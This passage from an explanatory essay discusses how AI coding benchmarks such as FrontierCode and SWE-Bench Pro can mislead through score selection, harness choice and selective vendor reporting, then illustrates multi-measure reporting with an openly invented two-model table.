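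The way Cognition picks each model's score adds a small bias. It runs a model five times at every reasoning effort and reports the effort with the best average. Suppose a model's true score is the same at every effort and each average has a standard deviation of one point. The best average will then be about 1.2 points too high for a model with five effort settings and 0.6 points too high for a model with two. That wouldn't change the top of the table for version 2.0, but it could reverse a one-point lead.

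The harness, which is the software around the model, can have a larger effect. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran the same models in two harnesses on the original SWE-Bench Pro and reported the results in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3 percent in a simple harness and 50.7 percent in OpenAI's Codex. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano scored 37.4 and 52.1 percent, so which model scored higher depended on the harness. FrontierCode uses several harnesses, so its scores describe combinations of model and harness.

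Cognition, which sells a coding agent and trains its own models, opens *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) with the model's score of 50.0 percent on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. A table further down shows that SWE-2 beat Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, by 73.0 to 67.4 percent, but lost by 27.3 to 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work on the command line. A buyer who read only the opening would think the two models were nearly equal.

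Version 2.0 still gives some reason to trust Cognition, which published the result even though SWE-2 dropped from third place among the eight models to sixth. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further. Both models lost points on version 2.0, but Kimi K3 lost slightly more, so SWE-2's lead over it grew from 5.8 points on version 1.1 to 6.2. Whatever SWE-2 gained from the extra training therefore seems to have carried over to new tasks, which makes it less likely that Cognition overfitted the model to the older version.

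FrontierCode is a serious attempt, and for changes to open-source projects it is probably more informative than a test score alone. It doesn't settle which number everyone should use, because its blockers reflect certain maintainers' judgment about particular projects, and a school or a bank would choose different blockers.

### A report with several numbers

A useful report gives each measure separately, with its sample size and uncertainty, so that readers can apply their own weights or gates. The table below does this with invented figures for models A and B, which wrote one program per task for 200 tasks. A program "passed" if it passed all of its tests. Two raters judged a random 60 of each model's programs without knowing which model had written them. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

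| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled, of 200 | 196 (95% to 99%) | 190 (91% to 97%) |
| Passed, of 200 | 160 (74% to 85%) | 140 (63% to 76%) |
| Had a serious fault, such as losing data, of 200 | 6 (1% to 6%) | 2 (0% to 4%) |
| Relevant, of 60 | 54 (80% to 95%) | 57 (86% to 98%) |
| Average readability, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Readability of 1 or 2, of 60 | 18 | 1 |

Below the table, the report should name the compiler, the harness and the model versions, say what counted as a serious fault, and show how well the raters agreed on each question. If it also gives an overall score, it should print the weights and show which weights would change the winner. Of these two models, A comes out ahead only if tests count for at least 79 percent of the score.

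In the table, the models' intervals for relevance overlap a lot, so 60 programs aren't enough to show that B writes more relevant code. The difference in readability is much clearer, and almost a third of A's rated programs were hard to read.

The purpose of the code determines which line to read first. For a teaching example, relevance should come first, because code that illustrates the wrong idea misleads students even if it runs well. In the attack-pattern study, such code would show a different attack from the one in the catalogue. Readability comes next, since students will learn by reading the code. The code should also compile, unless the lesson is about an error, but it doesn't need to handle every unusual input. Model B is the better choice for this purpose.

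Test results should count most for a library function, because many programs may call it with inputs its author never thought of, and most of its users will never read its code. The tests therefore have to cover boundary values and invalid inputs, and a serious fault should rule the function out. Readability matters mainly to the few people who maintain the library. Model A looks better on these figures, provided that somebody finds out what caused its six serious faults.

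For a change to a production system, the main measure should be whether maintainers would merge it, and passing the tests should be a minimum requirement. A team can measure this more reliably on its own project than it can infer it from a public benchmark. Its maintainers could review 50 AI changes mixed with some human changes that the team has already merged, without being told which are which. The share of human changes they reject would show how strict they are. The agent should then get a chance to respond to the review comments, which METR's agents didn't have. If most of the rejected changes need only one short round of corrections, the agent may save the team time even if few of its changes are merged on the first attempt.
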